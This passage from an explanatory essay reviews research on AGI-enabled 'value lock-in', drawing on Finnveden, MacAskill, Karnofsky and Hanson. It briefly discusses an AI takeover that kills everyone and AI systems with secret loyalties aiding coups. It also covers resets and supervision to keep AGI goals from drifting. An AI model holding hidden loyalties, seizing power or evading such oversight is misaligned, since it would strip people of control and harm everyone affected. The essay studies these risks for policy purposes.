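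Riedel and his coauthors expect that an institution run by AGI would be resilient to natural disasters. AI systems don't need food or breathable air, and pandemics can't infect them. The institution could keep copies of them in many well-protected places, and a few surviving sites could rebuild the rest. If it settled other planets and star systems, no disaster on Earth could destroy it. Supervolcanic eruptions account for almost all of the natural risk to humanity in Toby Ord's estimate. They would threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests for years, and machines with nuclear power could keep running through that.

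But machines depend on electricity, spare parts and factories that make advanced chips. A severe solar storm would do little direct harm to people on the ground, but it could knock out power grids over large areas. Before relying on its backups, an institution would have to make sure that the sites that survived a disaster could manufacture everything they needed. This seems achievable for an institution with no enemies and millions of years ahead of it, but at the start it might have only a few chip factories.

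### Space, aliens and the end of resources

An institution has to settle space to outlast the Earth. This would protect it from local disasters but make it harder to hold together. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant settlements could not ask the centre for instructions. Each would need its own full record of the institution's values and its own AI systems to apply them. The institution would also have to send aligned systems with every expedition, since it might never catch settlers who left with other plans. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the most distant settlements so far apart that they could neither help nor attack each other.

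Finnveden and colleagues accept that an alien civilisation could end such an institution. Dominating everyone on Earth wouldn't protect it from a civilisation that may be older and stronger. The institution could prepare by spreading quickly and building defences, but it couldn't stop aliens from arming themselves before it knew they existed.

Resources will also run out. The smallest stars can burn for trillions of years, and a civilisation could store some energy for use after that, but the supply within its reach is finite. Riedel and his coauthors therefore don't argue that an institution could last forever.

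### Vacuum decay

Neither backups nor distance would reliably protect an institution from an event that spread through space at nearly the speed of light, such as a decay of the vacuum. Physicists think that a spontaneous decay, if it is possible at all, is extremely unlikely even over cosmological timescales. The larger worry for a very long-lived institution is that somebody might cause one. A 2025 survey that Riedel co-wrote asked experts about this risk, though the survey wasn't about lock-in.

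Stone and colleagues looked for people who had published on vacuum decay or had expertise in related fields. The 20 who replied came from 17 institutions, and 17 of the 20 had published on vacuum decay. They answered anonymously and could not see each other's replies. The average doesn't show how widely they disagreed about whether our vacuum is unstable. Seven put the probability at 70–95%, and seven put it at 0–10%. Most gave roughly the same explanation, that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, predicts an unstable vacuum but is probably wrong or incomplete at the very high energies that matter here.

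Four of those who gave a 0% chance that advanced technology could trigger the decay argued that, if this were possible, the decay would already have happened, either in the hot early universe or in some natural event since. Those who answered 90% or more reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that the laws of physics allow. They suggested artificial black holes or a particle accelerator as large as the Sun as possible triggers. Several physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. Stone and colleagues speculate that the same fear led some respondents to give lower probabilities.

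*Destroying the universe*, a later essay on the physics, casts doubt on the argument that nature would already have triggered the decay. Cosmic rays have collided at enormous energies, but almost always two particles at a time, so they provide little evidence about a carefully arranged collision of many. Triggering decay through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, would take less than a kilojoule (about a quarter of a food calorie). But a civilisation would have to put many Higgs particles into one precisely coordinated state, and no known method comes close. Taking into account this difficulty and other, less well-understood routes, the author estimates a 90% chance that our vacuum is unstable and a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately make it decay.

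If it could, one hostile or careless group of settlers could destroy most of what everyone else had built. The author concludes that leaving space settlement entirely unregulated would be unwise. This gives people who dislike lock-in a reason to want some lasting control over settlers. But the destruction might not be total. If settlers spread outwards at the speed of light, a bubble that started behind them would never catch up with those at the frontier.

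### How confident the authors are

Several of these dangers would be smaller for lock-in that lasts millions of years on Earth, the case Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about. An institution that stayed on Earth and stopped developing new technology would face fewer unfamiliar situations and new weapons, and would have no settlers to keep track of. It would also be less likely to build anything that could trigger vacuum decay.

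To last for trillions of years, an institution run by AGI would have to leave the solar system and keep its values across distances too great for central control. Leaving aliens aside, the authors lean towards thinking this is feasible, but they consider only their lower bound of 20% for its probability fairly well supported.

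## How others have used and disputed the argument

### Why it matters to longtermists

Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics often reply that almost nothing people do now could have a predictable effect on it. They argue that new rulers undo reforms and new generations drop old beliefs, so most efforts will "wash out" over millions of years. Extinction seems to be an exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it. If both points are right, longtermists should work on preventing extinction rather than on improving the future in other ways.

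The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that that conclusion fails if people can also fix values for as long as civilisation lasts, because it then matters a great deal which values they fix. MacAskill had asked Finnveden to write the 2022 report.

MacAskill also thinks that extinction is less of a special case than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On these figures, the chance that the region would stay empty is at most about 25%. Someone who expects the replacements to be, on average, as good as human civilisation should therefore value preventing extinction about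 75% less than if nobody would replace us.

Someone who expects the replacements to be worse is predicting how good different civilisations would be. So are people who call AI takeover a disaster for the long run. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so they must think that civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while ruling out any judgement about whether the United States or China should lead the world. One could answer that all human futures resemble each other far more than they resemble a future run by AI, but he replies that human futures probably differ enormously in value too.

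### The gap in Karnofsky's series

Karnofsky argued in his "most important century" series that AI able to automate science could make this century the most important in history. In November 2021, he named lock-in as one of the series' two weakest points and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Many of the causes of past change that Karnofsky listed, such as the deaths of rulers and natural disruptions, also appear in the 2022 report. He added that most modern governments would rather improve society than freeze it. He thought advanced technology could weaken all of these causes, but he was less sure about attacks from outside, since digital societies could still fight each other.

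He thought military competition could end in several ways. The first country to automate science might quickly gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to stay out of each other's territory, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. But if competition continued, he thought the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might populate most of the galaxy, which would make the long run predictable even though no one had chosen that outcome.

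Karnofsky thought most of his series would hold even without lock-in. In his view, this century would still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, even if billions of unpredictable years followed.

The 2022 report filled much of the gap. Finnveden and colleagues explained how error correction would work and addressed the possibility, which Karnofsky's post hardly touches, that an AI system's goals might change as it learns. They did much less on competition. They argue that a world government, or something similarly far-reaching, would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. They consider the absence of a world government so far to be weak evidence about the future, because the necessary technology is recent. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether enough of the world would ever want one.

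### How likely is lock-in?

Finnveden and colleagues devote a few pages to why people might pursue stability. They point out that a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up over time, but the rest of their case is about motives and costs.

Some rulers have wanted to control the distant future. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. People who aren't tyrants can have the same motive. Libertarians, for example, might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People who are very unsure what the future should look like might want lasting conditions that let later generations think it through.

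Stability would cost something, but a society with AGI could be extremely rich. People who already had most of what they wanted could give up some further wealth without much loss. Others might always want more resources for their cause, but if they cared about the distant future as much as the present, they would have an even stronger reason to pay for stability, because most of the resources they could ever use are in space.

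A more speculative suggestion is that AI could help rival powers to agree. Countries sometimes fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Two rivals could design an AI system to pursue an agreed compromise and give it enough military power to enforce the terms. This might remove a cause of war, but the rivals would first have to trust each other's work on the system.

Leaders might also want stability for selfish reasons. AI systems could think and invent much faster than people, so an AI-run world might go through much war and upheaval in a single year. A leader who only wanted to stay alive and in power for a normal lifetime would need institutions far more stable than today's. Once that leader had set up treaty enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might take few extra resources.

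An institution could also increase its stability gradually. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each stage. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, they need only 17 stages to pass a million years, and their chance of getting that far is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. Their chance of passing a trillion years, which takes 37 stages, is about 2%. If they instead start with a 10% risk of failure and halve it with each new stage, their chance of never failing is about 81%. So the outcome depends mostly on whether the leaders keep getting better at holding on to power.

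MacAskill acknowledges that his account of how AGI could preserve values follows the 2022 report. In his version, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it through the army and police. He compares reloading the original AGI to being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

He goes further than the report in describing how values could last without a single dominant power. A country could entrench its own constitution this way and then keep a share of world power. Two countries could build their armed forces to obey a joint treaty, if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do. Governments might also be able to design citizens, human or artificial, who sincerely supported them, which would remove the need for the surveillance that the report discusses at length.

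MacAskill calls it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects, but he doesn't give a probability of lock-in. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance and standard deviation both measure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, but standard deviation is more intuitive, and it would fall by only about 18%. So even on MacAskill's estimate, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100.

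MacAskill's evidence that people will try to lock in their values is mostly historical. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Catholic Mass. These cases show that rulers often try to suppress rival beliefs, and the English one also shows how quickly a successor can reverse the policy. MacAskill would say that Mary's death made the reversal possible, and that a ruler with AGI might not have to die.

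### Would competition keep values changing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep a society's values fixed while it had competitors. He published both criticisms discussed here before the report came out, so neither is a response to it.

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson (2021) responded to Karnofsky's suggestion that rulers could program a virtual world to reset whenever something important changed. A totalitarian government survives by preventing potential rebels from coordinating, which requires spies, censorship and control of schools. Hanson argued that these measures are expensive and that a society that uses them tends to lose to rivals that don't.

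Hanson thought resetting a digital society would have even greater drawbacks. In his book *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by emulated human brains, the emulations do nearly all the work, including building and cooling the computers they run on. Most have to work most of the time to afford to exist. Resetting them would leave a workforce that knew how to use only the equipment and organisations of an earlier period. Hanson expected working arrangements and relations with outsiders to keep changing even after technology had nearly stopped improving.

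He made an exception for a world government, and for places so easy to defend that their rulers could ignore outsiders. "I do worry about such scenarios," he wrote. Karnofsky replied in the comments that these conditions would make him much more worried about lock-in if the technology for resetting societies existed. He added that rulers could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, so they would lose less by doing so. The two seem to agree fairly closely about what a secure world government could do, but they differ more over whether competition will last.

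Hanson's point about cost also applies to the 2022 report's safeguards, since resets and monitoring use resources that a rival could put into growth. If two economies start the same size and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will be nearly three times as large as the other after a century and roughly 20,000 times as large after a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the institution has no serious rivals.

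However, they also mention that an institution with rivals would benefit if anyone could give an AI system any goal without making it less capable. Competition would then no longer favour some values over others. A state devoted to preserving a religion could use the same technology and strategies as a state that cared only about growth. The religious state could concentrate on winning first and turn to its religion later.

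In a talk that doesn't address the report, Carlsmith raises a worry that applies to this answer. He asks whether people who value things like beauty or the prevention of suffering could lose out to "locust-like" value systems, which seek growth and power for their own sake, even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. A state that values beauty presumably wants to spend something on it eventually. If it keeps postponing that spending in order to compete, in practice it behaves like a state that seeks growth and power for their own sake.

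How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. The resources within reach are finite, so growth must eventually slow, and the outcome then depends on whether each group can defend what it already has. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so hard to conquer that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Different value systems could then survive side by side without a world government. He acknowledges that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found a way around them. It is unclear whether the most advanced weapons would favour attackers or defenders, so Hanson's objection could still apply to any world with several strong powers.

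Hanson (2022) reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published in August 2022, two months before the report. MacAskill had warned that AGI could let a ruling ideology last as long as civilisation, partly because software doesn't age. Hanson replied that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. He said the values of software often change too, and that although software doesn't die, it "consistently rots". He also thought a world takeover would require one AI system to become vastly more capable than everyone else very quickly, which he considered unlikely.

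Finnveden and colleagues cite Hanson's review but don't answer it point by point. Their best reply is that no firm or nation has ever been able to consult exact copies of its founders. Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values separate from everything else they learn. Finnveden and colleagues share some of that doubt, which is why they propose resets and supervision. Their argument also doesn't require a sudden takeover, because they imagine most of the world's powers founding the institution together. But these points answer Hanson only on what is possible, and he was mainly disputing MacAskill's predictions.

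Hanson was also concerned about MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill hoped for a "long reflection", perhaps many centuries in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, could debate its values before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to enforce all this could itself freeze the world's values. Competition might also make values converge in the long run, but he guesses central regulation would do so much faster. He suspects many people favour regulation because they are sure their current values are right and fear those values would lose in open competition.

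MacAskill favors regulation because he thinks open competition has its own bias. He argued in the book that, without rules, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would suppress the others, whether or not they were morally better. Neither side can therefore appeal to a neutral option. In warning about central power, Hanson assumes that such a power could keep values stable, so on that point he is closer to the report than his doubts about immortality suggest.

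### What to do about it

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the 2022 report the "best extended discussion of lock-in", though MacAskill had a part in commissioning it. They include value lock-in among the challenges that very rapid AI progress could force on governments within a few years. They argue that people can't leave all of these challenges to future AI advisers, because some opportunities to act may close before good advisers exist. They also warn that AI-enforced treaties could remain binding even if both sides came to regret them.

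MacAskill proposes policies in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), though he expects that many of the ideas will prove misguided or even harmful. Several would make it harder for anyone to become dominant. He draws on a paper about AI-enabled coups by Finnveden, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They warn that AI systems could be loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties, and that a small group could gain sole access to powerful military or hacking abilities. Governments could test AI systems thoroughly, require them to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

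MacAskill wants to stop even a democracy from dominating the world, since it might become autocratic once its leaders no longer needed people to work or fight. This conflicts with his suggestion to slow AI progress by giving one country or coalition a clear lead, so that it can pause without being overtaken. He recognises the conflict and prefers versions of this plan in which several companies or democratic countries share power.

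MacAskill also proposes delaying the large-scale use of resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war. New laws could require international agreement before anyone claimed resources outside the solar system. MacAskill thinks such a requirement might meet little resistance now, while most officials consider the prospect remote. Enforcing it later could be much harder, and an authority able to stop every unauthorised launch would have the kind of power that worries Hanson.

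Another proposal is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

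Expiry dates can weaken laws that protect people from whoever is in power. If a ban on coups or a guarantee of minority rights lapsed every 20 years, its opponents would only have to block its renewal. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability might protect against bad values, and they cite Toby Ord's idea of locking in a commitment to minimise lock-in. MacAskill made a similar point in *What We Owe the Future*. He now thinks temporary commitments are most compelling where people don't yet know the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space. It seems sensible to treat those questions differently from protections that let people change their minds later, such as free elections.

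Formation Research, a nonprofit start-up that works on what it calls lock-in risk, suggests that a permanent rule against banning criticism might be worth having, because it would let people keep questioning everything else. But it warns that later generations may regret locking in what seems good now, just as we would regret it if an earlier society had locked in slavery. Its founder discussed these ideas with Riedel and Finnveden, among others.

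The organisation uses "lock-in" more broadly than the 2022 report does. It is most concerned about situations that are harmful, oppressive, persistent and widespread, and it counts North Korea under the Kim family as an example. Its plans include studying recommendation algorithms, testing language models for behaviour that could contribute to lock-in, and advising the organisations that use them. This work could help identify early warning signs, but evidence about effects that last for years or decades is of little use in judging whether an institution could last for a million years.
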